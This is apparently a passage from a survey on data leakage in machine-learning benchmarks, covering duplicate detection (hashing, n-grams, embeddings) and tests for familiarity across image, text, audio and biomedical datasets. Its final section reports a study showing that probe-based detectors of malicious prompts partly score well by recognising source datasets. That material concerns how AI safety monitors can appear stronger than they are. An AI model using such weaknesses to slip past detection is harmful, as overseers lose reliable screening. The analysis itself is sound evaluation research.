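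Alignment was a better predictor. It is defined as the cosine similarity between the embedding of a test image and the embedding of its correct label, measured before any fine-tuning. Accuracy after fine-tuning could be almost zero for images with very low alignment and was close to perfect for those with high alignment.

They applied this to five standard benchmarks, including PACS and OfficeHome. They discarded images with alignment below 0.15, because too many were mislabelled, and above 0.4, because many contained the object's name as text. They then split the rest at 0.21, roughly where accuracy began to rise sharply. The table shows average accuracy on each part. CLIPood and the combination of MIRO and MPA are designed to preserve much of what the model learned in pretraining.

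| Model | Aligned images | Misaligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the source domains | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The last row approximates the best achievable score. CLIPood comes within about six points of it on aligned images but falls nearly nineteen points short on misaligned ones. The newer CLIPood is no better than the older combination on misaligned images, so its small lead on the full benchmarks comes from images that CLIP already handled well.

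Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining instead of learning new general features. The table only partly supports this. CLIPood outperformed the untouched pretrained model by 5.7 points on aligned images and 9.0 on misaligned ones. Fine-tuning therefore did teach it something useful about images on which CLIP had performed poorly, although those images also left more room for improvement.

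The names of the two parts, "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", are misleading if read as describing what LAION contains. CLIP classifies images using the same similarities that define alignment, so low alignment mainly identifies images that are hard for CLIP to classify. LAION may still contain many similar images with unhelpful captions. In most of the benchmarks, misaligned images also tend to show the labelled object at a smaller size, and even the model trained on the test domain did worse on them. The split is an easy way to check whether a method adds anything to a pretrained model, but it doesn't identify an unseen domain.

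### Semantic duplicates in language-model training

In text, two examples can be related without sharing any wording. Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as a training item from which a model could learn everything it needs to solve a test item. For example, one programming test asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data of the language model Olmo 3 contain a differently written function that does the same thing.

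Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one of these duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was in the training data word for word. Olmo's developers have since corrected this error.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues divided each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. Scores on the unseen half show whether the model learned more than the particular problems it trained on. They also tested the model on a related benchmark. For MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, they used TrueDetective, and for MBPP they used another programming test, HumanEval.

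| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, heavily altered semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

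Training on semantic duplicates of one half of MuSR raised accuracy by 22 points on both halves but hardly changed the score on TrueDetective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

This resembles the second CLIP experiment. The model had not trained on duplicates of the unseen problems, so that half had no sample contamination, but it had trained on other problems of the same kind. A developer who removed every relative of one test problem would still get an inflated score for it if relatives of the other problems remained.

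The evidence that the gains were shallow is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so the test may be too hard to show a real improvement. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, which suggests the model learned something useful about programming. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped. The most useful kind raised accuracy on the seen half from 36.9% to 39.2%, none raised it on the unseen half, and the most heavily altered ones lowered it by more than eight points on both halves.

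As another check, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its training data that were most similar to the benchmark without being duplicates. This produced no clear gain, which they take as evidence that similarity of topic isn't enough to improve performance. The comparison is weak for MuSR, because the training data contained nothing much like it (the highest similarity was only about 0.4).

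The table's results come from fine-tuning on duplicates alone, which no developer would do by accident. A more realistic experiment took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, four for each problem. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen half was higher than without the duplicates by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 and by 9.9 points for Qwen3. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because accuracy without the duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

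The experiment used the duplication rate estimated for MBPP, four duplicates per 10,000 examples, and applied it to MuSR, for which no natural duplicates had been found in the Olmo data. It therefore shows what would happen if MuSR were as contaminated as MBPP. The three models have between seven and nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It is unknown how large the effect is in the strongest current models, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment where the developer keeps the training data private.

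Spiesberger and colleagues also discuss the objection that developers may not need models that generalise to unseen kinds of task if they can include every common task in training. A model trained on everything its users ask for is useful even if its generalisation is shallow. They accept that this argument, which applies the use-based view to language models, has force. They reply that developers who take this approach should say so, because a benchmark score then measures performance on familiar kinds of problem. They add that even very good interpolation between familiar problems may not amount to the ability to solve new ones.

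## Finding related examples in the data

Researchers should ideally find related examples before training any model, so that they can remove them or keep them on one side of a split. Each search method detects some kinds of relation and misses others, so careful audits combine several.

### Records of origin

The most direct method is to compare records of where the data came from, such as the person, family, device, site or parent dataset. This takes almost no computing, and it can link examples that look nothing alike. Most of the work is making the records comparable. *Omni-Embed-Audio* (2026) checks two audio datasets for overlap by matching YouTube IDs. One dataset adds a "Y" before each ID and ".wav" after it, so comparing the unedited IDs would have found no matches.

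Whether researchers find overlap depends on what they compare, such as patients or collection sites. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) covers microscope images of tissue from a large public cancer collection. The training and test sets of one benchmark, WSI-Bench, shared 83.1% of their cases. Those of another, WSI-VQA, had no patients in common, but the overlap in the sites that collected the tissue was 100%. WSI-VQA can therefore test whether a model generalises to new patients, but not to new hospitals.

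Tracing parent datasets can also expose faults in official splits. *MMATR-X* (2026) reports that 160 radar images were in both its pretraining data and a test set. Both collections drew on the same parent dataset and kept its split, which already had duplicates across the training and test sets.

Records showing which examples are related are often missing. The Nickparvar brain scans have no patient identifiers, so Vangala and colleagues tried to match each image to its original in the Figshare collection, which does identify patients. Most of the test images had no match. Records can also be ambiguous. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, found that some of Figshare's 233 patient identifiers differ only in their final letters. Ignoring those letters would merge 42 identifiers into 18. The dataset's author advised treating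 the 42 as separate people, but the original scan records were not available to confirm this.

### Exact hashes

Researchers can find exact copies by computing a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, for each file and looking for repeats. The hash is a short code that is always the same for identical files and almost always different for files that differ even slightly. This method is fast even for millions of files, but it misses any copy that someone has resized or saved again. In the SARTAJ collection, 22.3% of the test images are byte-for-byte copies of training images, while 65.7% have a near-duplicate in the training set.

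Hashing the data the model receives is better than hashing the files they came from, because different files can produce identical inputs. Larson and Leach found that 14.9% of the test images in the malware benchmark MalNet-Tiny were identical, pixel for pixel, to a training image, even though repeated program files had already been removed. Two Android apps can have the same code but different signing certificates, and the benchmark's images show only the code.

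### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash gives similar images similar codes. *MONET* (2026), which describes the construction of a large image dataset, uses a common 64-bit version:

1. Convert the image to greyscale and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine.
3. Keep the 8-by-8 block of coefficients for the coarsest patterns.
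4. Write 1 for each coefficient above the median of the block and 0 for the rest.

Suppose the median is 2 and the first row of coefficients is 41, −7, 12, 3, −15, 8, 1, −2. That row becomes 10110100. If re-encoding the image changes the 3 to 1 and the 1 to 3, the row becomes 10100110. The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions where they differ, which is 2 here if the other seven rows stay the same.

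The table shows full hashes for four invented brain scans. Each pair of characters stands for one row of eight bits, so 10110100 is written B4.

| Image | 64-bit hash | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan | B4 2D 96 E1 5A 3C C3 69 | – |
| Re-encoded copy | A6 2D 96 E1 5A 3C C3 69 | 2 |
| Another patient's scan | B4 2D 9A E1 5A 3C C9 69 | 4 |
| Cropped copy | 78 1E 96 D2 5A 3C C3 69 | 12 |

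No threshold separates the two copies from the other patient's scan. At a threshold of 2, the search finds the re-encoded copy but misses the cropped one. At 4, it still misses the cropped copy and also falsely matches the other patient's scan. At 12, it finds both copies but keeps the false match, and in a real collection it would probably return many more false matches.

Real perceptual hashes have the same weaknesses. According to *MONET*, they tolerate mild compression, resizing and small overlays, but not flips, crops or colour shifts. Unrelated images with a similar layout can also have hashes with a distance of only 1. This is a particular problem for medical scans, which all show the same anatomy in nearly the same position.

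Comparing two hashes is very fast, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the dataset's size. The 565,000 medical images that Kirchhoff and colleagues collected form about 160 billion pairs, so the team used an index that retrieves each image's likely nearest neighbours without comparing every pair. They also made the hashes available for comparison online, which lets others check their own scans for overlap without sharing the images.

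### Setting the threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to label a sample of pairs by hand. Kirchhoff and colleagues used a longer hash of 4,096 bits for their three-dimensional scans and flagged pairs that differed in at most 100 bits. They labelled 1,000 flagged and 4,000 unflagged pairs, each consisting of an image and its closest match. Of the flagged pairs, 989 were duplicates, so false matches were rare. But 974 of the 4,000 unflagged pairs were also duplicates, many of them different reconstructions of the same scan.

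They deliberately chose a strict threshold to keep the flagged pairs reliable. More than half of the 118,000 duplicate pairs they reported came from searches tailored to particular datasets and from tracing overlaps by hand. The labelled sample can't be used to estimate what share of all duplicates the hash missed, because its mix of flagged and unflagged pairs doesn't reflect how common each kind is. For leakage, missing a related example is usually worse than flagging a false match, since a miss can leave the score inflated, while a false match mainly removes some usable data.

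Checking matches against existing class labels takes less effort. Larson and Leach counted two malware images as a match if the distance between them was at most 4. On five of seven benchmarks, at most 0.15% of matched pairs had different labels, compared with 50–99% of random pairs. They treat this share as an upper bound on false matches, but it misses false matches between different programs that share a label. To check for those, they also compared the programs' bytes directly on one benchmark, MOTIF. The median distance between programs was at most 4 for matched pairs and 280 for other pairs from the same malware family.

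Researchers can also run the search on a control dataset that they believe has no duplicates. Vangala and colleagues tried a 64-bit hash with a threshold of 5, a common setting, on a set of children's chest X-rays. It flagged 93% of the test images as copies of training images, so they didn't trust the 63% figure that the same setting gave for the Nickparvar test images.

They switched to measuring the correlation between 64-by-64-pixel thumbnails. At a threshold of 0.98, this flagged none of the X-rays but did flag the 460 brain scans with near-twins mentioned earlier. A threshold of 0.995 still flagged 432 brain scans, so the count depends little on the exact value. The control is slightly circular, because they judged the X-rays clean partly by the same correlation test. Still, it is hard to believe that 93% of the X-rays had copies that this test missed.

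Researchers can test a search for copies by planting known copies in the data. In *Detecting and mitigating doppelgänger bias in microbiome data*, a search for nearly identical samples of bacteria found the pairs that the researchers had planted in a simulated dataset. Success in such a test is little evidence that the search would find other kinds of copy.

Many audits use a loose search to collect candidates and a stricter test to confirm them, rather than relying on one threshold. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) accepts brain scans as near-duplicates only if their hashes differ by at most 6 bits and their thumbnails have a correlation of at least 0.95. Confirmation can rule out every candidate. In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a cell biology benchmark, perceptual hashing produced 22,768 candidate matches between training and test images. A stricter criterion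 left 45, and manual review confirmed none of them.

### Overlapping word sequences

For text, a common method is to break each document into short word sequences and count how many two documents share. "Sort the list and remove every repeated number" contains six three-word sequences. Changing "number" to "word" replaces one of them, so the two sentences share five sequences and have seven distinct ones between them. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct ones, is 5/7, or about 0.71.

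Jaccard similarity is low when a short test question appears inside a long web page, because most of the page's sequences are not in the question. Containment avoids this by dividing the number of shared sequences by the number in the shorter text, so a question copied in full scores 1. *OmniVCBench* flags text pairs with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.80 or a containment of at least 0.90. Changing one word in a short text can be enough to put a copy below these thresholds. For instance, the search would miss the example above, where the containment is 5/6, or 0.83.

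To reduce computation, *OmniVCBench* first finds candidates by comparing a short signature of each text. This works well for copied passages and light edits, but it can't detect paraphrases or translations. "Delete duplicates from an array, then order it" describes much the same program as the example but shares no three-word sequence with it. This is why standard filters removed so few of the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data.

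### Nearest neighbours in an embedding

An embedding search looks for the examples with the most similar embeddings, as the CLIP experiments did with images. It can find related examples that differ in almost every pixel or word, including crops and paraphrases. It takes more computation than hashing because the network has to process every example, and it also returns many examples that only share a subject.

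*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, therefore uses embeddings only to find candidates. The researchers considered perceptual hashing unsuitable for these documents, whose near-duplicates include different pages made from the same template. For each test document, the audit retrieves the ten training documents with the most similar CLIP embeddings, then compares the text and detailed images of the pages. To check the method, the researchers drew 1,528 candidate pairs from all 16 document categories. They included randomly chosen pairs as well as the closest matches, which alone would make almost any search look accurate.

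### Aligning signals and sequences

Two clips from one recording can contain mostly the same sound but seem different when compared moment by moment. Suppose one clip covers seconds 0 to 7 of the recording and another covers seconds 2 to 9. Cross-correlation slides one clip along the other and calculates the correlation at each offset. At an offset of two seconds, the five shared seconds line up and their correlation is 1. Testing every offset for every pair is slow, so researchers usually align only the candidates from a faster search. They won't find any related clips that the faster search misses.

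Comparing DNA or protein sequences requires allowing for gaps as well as shifts. Compared letter by letter from the start, ACGTTAGC and ACGTAGC agree in only the first four places. With one gap added, the shorter sequence becomes ACGT-AGC and matches the longer one in seven of eight places. A researcher can then treat two sequences as related if the percentage of matching letters is above some threshold.

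The right percentage depends on which relation matters. *Duplicates, redundancies and inconsistencies in the primary nucleotide databases* points out that a simple threshold finds only one kind of duplicate. Earlier researchers had distinguished repeated submissions of the same gene, which are nearly identical, from different genes in the same family. Removing only near-identical sequences would leave members of a test gene's family in the training set, which is leakage if the claim is that a model generalises to new families.

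### Copies and shifted slices in infant sounds

*How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (Wu, 2026) shows how much related data can remain after a search for exact copies. In an audit of infant sounds, Wu first compared file hashes and names across several public datasets and removed 1,247 repeated clips. The "hungry" recordings in one dataset were exact copies of those in another.

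Wu then split each dataset, keeping clips on the same side if the available records linked them, and searched for related clips that still ended up on opposite sides. The fingerprint in the table is a 64-bit perceptual hash for sound. Wu ran the slower waveform alignment only on candidates from the fingerprint and embedding searches.

| Pairs found across the split | donateacry | Baby Crying Sound | CryClass |
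|---|---|---|---|
| Identical file hash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fingerprints at most one bit apart | 8 | 12 | 42 |
| Embedding similarity above 0.995 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Waveform alignment | 0 | 5 | 13 |

The 13 CryClass pairs had identical waveforms but different file hashes, because someone had exported the same recordings again. The embedding search returned only seven pairs in that dataset, so it missed at least six of these pairs at the chosen threshold. The five Baby Crying Sound pairs were slices of one long recording of laughter, shifted by one to two seconds. That dataset's records listed every clip as its own group, so they didn't link the slices.

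Wu removed the 65 test clips flagged by any of the searches and rescored five sets of sound features, four from pretrained networks and one handcrafted. When training and test clips came from the same dataset, macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight) changed by between −0.072 and +0.015. The largest drop, from 0.521 to 0.449, came from removing eight of donateacry's 78 test clips. Waveform alignment had not confirmed any of the eight as copies. On CryClass, three of the five scores fell by 0.029 to 0.053 and the other two rose slightly.

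Wu concluded that related clips had not systematically inflated the scores. The mixed changes are consistent with that, but they don't measure inflation, because the models still trained on the relatives of the removed clips. The test sets also became very small, as Wu removed 44 of the 120 CryClass clips and 13 of the 30 Baby Crying Sound clips.

A separate search for matches between datasets is more relevant to domain generalisation. It found 157 pairs of donateacry and CryClass clips with an embedding similarity above 0.98. A threshold of 0.99 would have left only 15 pairs, all of which a second network also matched, while 0.95 would have flagged 1,592. Wu removed all 312 clips in suspicious pairs between datasets and retrained models with three of the networks. Models trained on CryClass and tested on donateacry then scored higher than before with each network, for example 0.803 instead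 of 0.786. So there is no sign that copies had inflated the earlier scores, although removing them also changed the test set.

### Near-duplicates between cancer studies

Holding out a whole dataset doesn't guarantee that its examples are unrelated to the training data. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper on a software package that checks for leakage, examined gene-expression data for 2,015 samples from 14 ovarian cancer studies. The task was to predict whether a patient would survive for three years. When Korkmaz held out one study at a time, 21,435 near-duplicate pairs were still split between the training and test sets, compared with 33,885 when using random folds.

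Some overlap between public studies is to be expected. According to *BioDataome*, a database of such studies, researchers reuse samples, especially from control groups, and resubmit them as new datasets. Korkmaz suggests the pairs are probably repeat measurements, or nearly identical profiles from patients in more than one study.

Repeat sampling of the same patients can't explain most of the pairs. With 21,435 pairs among 2,015 samples, each sample has an average of 21 near-duplicates in other studies, and typical patients are very unlikely to have been sampled that often. Korkmaz counted every pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 and did not verify them, so many may just be tumours from different patients with similar gene activity. Labelling some pairs by hand or running the search on unrelated patients would have helped show whether the threshold was too loose.

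The effect on the score is also unknown. Korkmaz argues that the duplicates did not inflate the result when whole studies were held out, because repeat samples from one study stay together. But the 21,435 pairs each link samples from two different studies, so this argument doesn't apply to them. Switching to random folds raised the AUC from 0.682 to 0.717, but random folds also let the model learn other patterns specific to each study.

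### Relatives that a search of the data can miss

An embedding keeps the features that were useful for its network's training task and may discard a feature that another model relies on. The pneumonia model described earlier recognised a hospital partly by a metal token on its X-rays. An embedding from a network trained on ordinary photographs might barely encode the token, and X-rays from that hospital would then not appear as close neighbours.

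The malware benchmark MOTIF provides some indirect evidence of this problem. Larson and Leach found near-duplicates for far fewer of its programs when they compared measured features of the code than when they compared images. A search based on those features would have missed most of the near-copies available to an image model. Searching the data in the form the model receives reduces this risk, and so does using several different embeddings.

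Other related examples may not look alike. Li and Oluwadare screened all 4.69 million pairs of images in the Figshare brain-tumour collection and found no exact copies and little sign of near-duplicates between patients. Yet four networks had balanced accuracy 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher when slices from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. A looser search would have found some of these related slices, because neighbouring slices looked similar, but slices from distant parts of one brain can look quite different. In a further experiment, Li and Oluwadare couldn't separate the effect of the patient's identity from that of shared anatomy or scanner settings.

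Twins are harder to find, because their scans show two different brains. Scans from hospitals that follow the same imaging protocol can also be related without any two being close matches. Finding these relations usually requires records of family or site, and without them a researcher may have no way to tell that two examples are related. So a search that finds no matches can't establish that the training and test data are independent. For this reason, *OmniVCBench* reports no confirmed overlap instead of claiming that its data are free of leakage.

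## Testing whether a model relies on familiarity

A search may reveal that Bea's twin is in the training set, but it can't show whether the model used the twin's scans when it classified Bea's. To find out, the researcher has to test the model, or test whether the data make this possible. Some tests need only predictions that the researcher already has, and these are the easiest to misread. Others require retraining the model.

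### Test items with and without relatives

The easiest check is to compare the model's accuracy on test items that have a relative in the training set with its accuracy on the rest. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test items have relatives, and the model is right on 95% of those and 75% of the others. The model could be more accurate on the 300 because it recognises their similarity to training items, or because they are easier.

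Test items with related examples in the training data may well be easier, because common, typical cases tend to appear in several places and models do well on them anyway. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier problems in CodeForces, a programming test, were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data.

To distinguish between the two explanations, the researcher replaces the training examples related to the test items with the same number of unrelated ones, retrains the model, and scores it on the same test items.

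| Training data | Items with relatives | Other items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives included | 95% | 75% | 81% |
| Relatives replaced by unrelated examples | 85% | 75% | 78% |

The items are the same in both rows, so the 10-point fall from 95% to 85% comes from familiarity, not difficulty. The other 10 points of the original gap remain when the relatives are removed from training, so they reflect easier items. In the notation used earlier, a_r is 0.95, a_u is 0.75 and b is 0.85. The inflation is therefore 0.3 × 10, or 3 points. Attributing the whole 20-point gap to familiarity would give 6 points.

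A gap of zero can also be misleading, as in the brain-tumour study, because related training data can make unusually hard test items look no harder than the rest.

Comparing items that have relatives in the training set with items that don't also misses any effect of familiarity that spreads to the items without them. In the realistic MuSR experiment described earlier, the duplicates raised Olmo 3's score by 16.9 points on the half they came from and by 11.4 points on the other half. The difference between the halves, about 5.5 points, would have understated the effect of the duplicates.

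### Retraining at equal size

Deleting related items from the training set makes it smaller, which can lower accuracy on everything. Suppose the scores in the example had fallen to 83% and 73%. The two-point fall on unrelated items could come from the smaller training set or from losing familiarity that had spread to them, as in MuSR. Keeping the training set the same size rules out the first explanation.

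The examples that replace the removed relatives should have the same mix of classes and sources. If there are no spare unrelated examples, the researcher can compare two reduced training sets, one without the relatives and one without the same number of other examples chosen at random. The malware study described earlier included size-matched runs to control for the amount of training data. Each version needs several runs because training results vary somewhat by chance.

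Even a well-controlled retraining measures only the effect of the relatives that the researcher found and removed. Any that remain keep b too high, so the test understates the inflation. The pruned CLIP models, for example, still had millions of drawings in their training data.

*Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) provides enough figures to repeat the worked comparison on real data. The task is to predict how strongly a small molecule, called a ligand, binds to a protein. Researchers usually train on the PDBbind database and test on CASF2016, a set of 285 protein–ligand complexes. Graber and colleagues found that about half of these complexes had a close match in PDBbind, with a similar protein and ligand in a similar position. They removed the matches from the training data, along with many redundant examples,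 and retrained their own model, GEMS.

The table shows the typical error on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference in binding strength. The paper reports the errors for all complexes and for those without relatives. The error for complexes with relatives can be calculated from these, at least approximately, because the mean squared error over all complexes is the weighted average of the two groups' mean squared errors.

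| Training data | 141 complexes with relatives | 144 without | All 285 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PDBbind | about 0.88 | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| Filtered PDBbind | about 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.31 |

With the full training data, the error was 0.60 lower on complexes with relatives. After filtering, the gap was only about 0.12, so most of the original gap seems to have come from familiarity.

However, the definition of a relative exaggerates the original gap. Graber and colleagues counted two complexes as related only if their measured binding strengths were also close, so a test complex that resembled a training complex with a very different binding strength went into the group without relatives. A model that copies binding strengths from similar training complexes will do badly on such a test complex, which raises the error in that group.

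They also didn't report a run with training sets of equal size, although the filtering removed about 12% of the training data. The smaller training set probably didn't cause the higher overall error, because the error on unrelated complexes went down. They also revised GEMS during the work, so the two rows may not come from exactly the same design.

Filtering affected other models differently. The error of Pafnucy, an older network, rose from 1.05 to 1.48, while GenScore's rose much less, to 1.36. Pafnucy was more accurate than GEMS with the relatives in training but less accurate without them, so the leak had changed which model appeared better.

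### A lookup baseline

A nearest-neighbour lookup only copies or averages the answers of the most similar training examples, so if it scores well, a model can do well on the test through familiarity alone.

Graber and colleagues predicted each complex's binding strength by averaging the values of the five most similar training complexes. The predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.716, competitive with some published neural networks. With the filtered training set, the correlation fell to 0.653. The filter itself caused part of this fall, because it removed similar complexes only when their binding strengths also matched, so the similar ones that remained gave misleading values.

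A high lookup score doesn't show that the tested model works by lookup. Roth found that duplicates help nearest-neighbour methods much more than logistic regression, so leaked data can be much more useful to a lookup than to the model under test.

A model that beats the lookup may still rely on familiarity. Pafnucy, trained on the full PDBbind data, had an error of 1.05 compared with the lookup's 1.52, but it lost most of that advantage when the related data were removed. A network can learn a better measure of similarity than the one the researcher chose for the lookup, and so make better use of the same related data.

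In *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025) tested a simple lookup on LIT-PCBA, which measures whether a method can pick out the molecules that act on each of 15 proteins. The lookup ranks test molecules by their similarity to the closest active molecule in the training set. It is scored by enrichment factor, which is how many times more active molecules appear in the top 1% of the ranking than would in a random order. The lookup's median score over the 15 proteins was 4.15, the same as the medians of two neural encoders from a method called CHEESE.

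Huang and colleagues conclude that leakage largely explains the high scores of neural networks on this benchmark. They also mention another possibility, that the encoders are no better than a trivial method.

The matching medians are weak evidence for either conclusion. All three medians come from one protein, MTORC1, where each method placed one of the 24 active test molecules in the top 1%. The methods' results differed widely on other proteins. For IDH1, the lookup found one of the nine active molecules, one encoder found none and the other found two.

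The methods also used different information. The encoders ranked molecules by their similarity to a few reference molecules supplied with the benchmark, while the lookup used all the active training molecules. When Huang and colleagues restricted the lookup to the supplied references, its median fell to 1.30. Comparing the methods molecule by molecule would reveal more about how the encoders work, because it would show whether they succeed mainly where the lookup does.

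### Predicting the source

Another test is to train a second classifier on the same features to predict each example's source, such as the person or dataset. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applies this test to movement recordings. When each child's recordings appeared in both the training and test sets, the classifier identified the child with perfect accuracy.

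A positive result shows that the features contain enough information to recognise the source, but not that the original model uses it. For example, a model that diagnoses autism could ignore everything that distinguishes one child from another within the same group.

Source and label can also be connected for legitimate reasons. If one hospital treats only severe cases, any feature that measures severity will help predict the hospital. A negative result isn't conclusive either, because a simple source classifier can miss a pattern that a more flexible model would find.

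### Shuffling labels between groups

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, developed a test that comes closer to measuring use. It applies to studies that collect many records from each person and split them at random. The test has four steps:

1. Split the records at random into training and test sets, so that people have records in both.
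2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's records the same new diagnosis.
3. Train the model on the shuffled diagnoses and score it against the shuffled diagnoses in the test set.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times to get a distribution of scores.

Suppose Ann and Ben have Parkinson's disease and Cal and Dee are healthy. After one shuffle of the labels between people, Ann and Cal are labelled as patients. Across many shuffles, nothing about the disease predicts the new labels, but a model that recognises Ann's voice can still predict hers, because her recordings have the same label in the training and test sets. A model that can't recognise people will have an average AUC of about 0.5 across the shuffles. A higher average means that it can recognise them and use this to predict their labels.

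Chaibub Neto and colleagues ran this test with random forests on smartphone data, shuffling the labels 1,000 times. For voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, the AUCs with shuffled labels were centred on 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of these, so the model did no better with real diagnoses than with shuffled ones.

In a task where 22 people tapped on a phone screen, the real AUC was at the upper end of the shuffled results, so the model had learned something about the disease as well as about the people.

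The shuffled scores fell as the researchers included more people, up to 240 for voice and 290 for tapping, which they attribute to individuals being harder to identify in a larger group. But the larger groups also had fewer records per person. The minimum dropped from 100 records each in the smallest group to 10 in the largest, so the model may also have had less opportunity to learn each person's characteristics.

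With shuffled labels, a model can do well only by recognising people, whereas a model trained on real diagnoses may find a rule based on the disease and rely less on identity. The AUC of 0.95 therefore doesn't measure how much recognising people inflates the real score. A real score in the middle of the shuffled ones also doesn't prove that the recordings contain no sign of the disease, because when recognising people already gives an AUC of 0.95, there is little room for anything else to improve it.

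Max Little argued that splitting by person makes models underfit, meaning that they miss part of the pattern. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this when they split by person. They concluded that underfitting couldn't explain the whole difference between the two splits, because the test with shuffled labels showed directly that the models were recognising people.

The autism study used the same shuffle after its classifier had identified the children, and again got scores above chance. The two tests are useful together because the source classifier shows that recognition is possible, and the shuffle shows that recognition can produce correct labels.

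The method needs a single label per group. For example, if both twins in each pair have the same diagnosis, a researcher could shuffle the diagnoses between families and then hold out one person at a time. A score reliably above chance would indicate that the model relied on the resemblance between twins. The method wouldn't work for Ada and Bea in the emotion study, because both sisters have scans under every label. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that restricted forms of shuffling might handle several labels per person, but they did not develop these methods.

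### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied several tests of this kind to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, inputs meant to make a language model break its rules. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. For each prompt, Fomin recorded a language model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing the text. He then trained a linear probe, in this case a logistic regression, to separate malicious from benign prompts using only these values.

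Fomin compared five-fold cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and test sets, with holding out one whole dataset at a time.

For the second test, Fomin merged two of the datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf. Both contain only malicious prompts with the same objective, and use the same system prompt (standing instructions to the model) before every input. If they had stayed separate, holding out Gandalf's 114 prompts would have left some 10,000 Mosscap prompts in training with the same instructions and the same label. A probe could then have classified Gandalf correctly just by recognising the instructions. The two datasets are therefore a group in the sense used here, even if no malicious prompt appears in both.

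| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A shortage of training data can't explain the lower scores, because holding out even the largest dataset leaves about 86% of the prompts for training, compared with 80% in five-fold cross-validation. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose which layer's activations to use by accuracy on the held-out datasets. This is a form of the oracle selection described earlier, and if anything it makes the scores in the right-hand column too high.

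The difference still isn't a pure measure of familiarity, because a new dataset may contain kinds of prompt that are harder to classify. Combining the predictions may also lower the AUC, since a separately trained probe scores each held-out dataset and the scores of different probes may not be comparable. The best threshold for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. But combining the predictions can't explain the whole difference, because the AUC within one of the datasets was only 0.655.

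Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising one of these is enough to get the label right. Accuracy also fell on mixed datasets, by an average of 12.5 percentage points across five of them, when the whole dataset was held out.

To find out whether the probes could recognise datasets, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 96.6% accurate using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. It was 89.1% accurate using the raw activations, as the main probe did. Fomin compares the 96.6% with 5.6%, the accuracy of picking one of 18 datasets at random. Always guessing the largest dataset would give about 14%, which is a fairer baseline but doesn't change the conclusion.

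The information needed to recognise a dataset overlapped with the information needed to detect malicious prompts. Fomin removed from the activations the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by an average of 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points after removing 16 random directions. If the removed directions had contained only shortcuts, accuracy should not have fallen. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one and falling by 34.4 on another.

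Fomin then looked for individual features that depended on a single dataset. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in the probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j).

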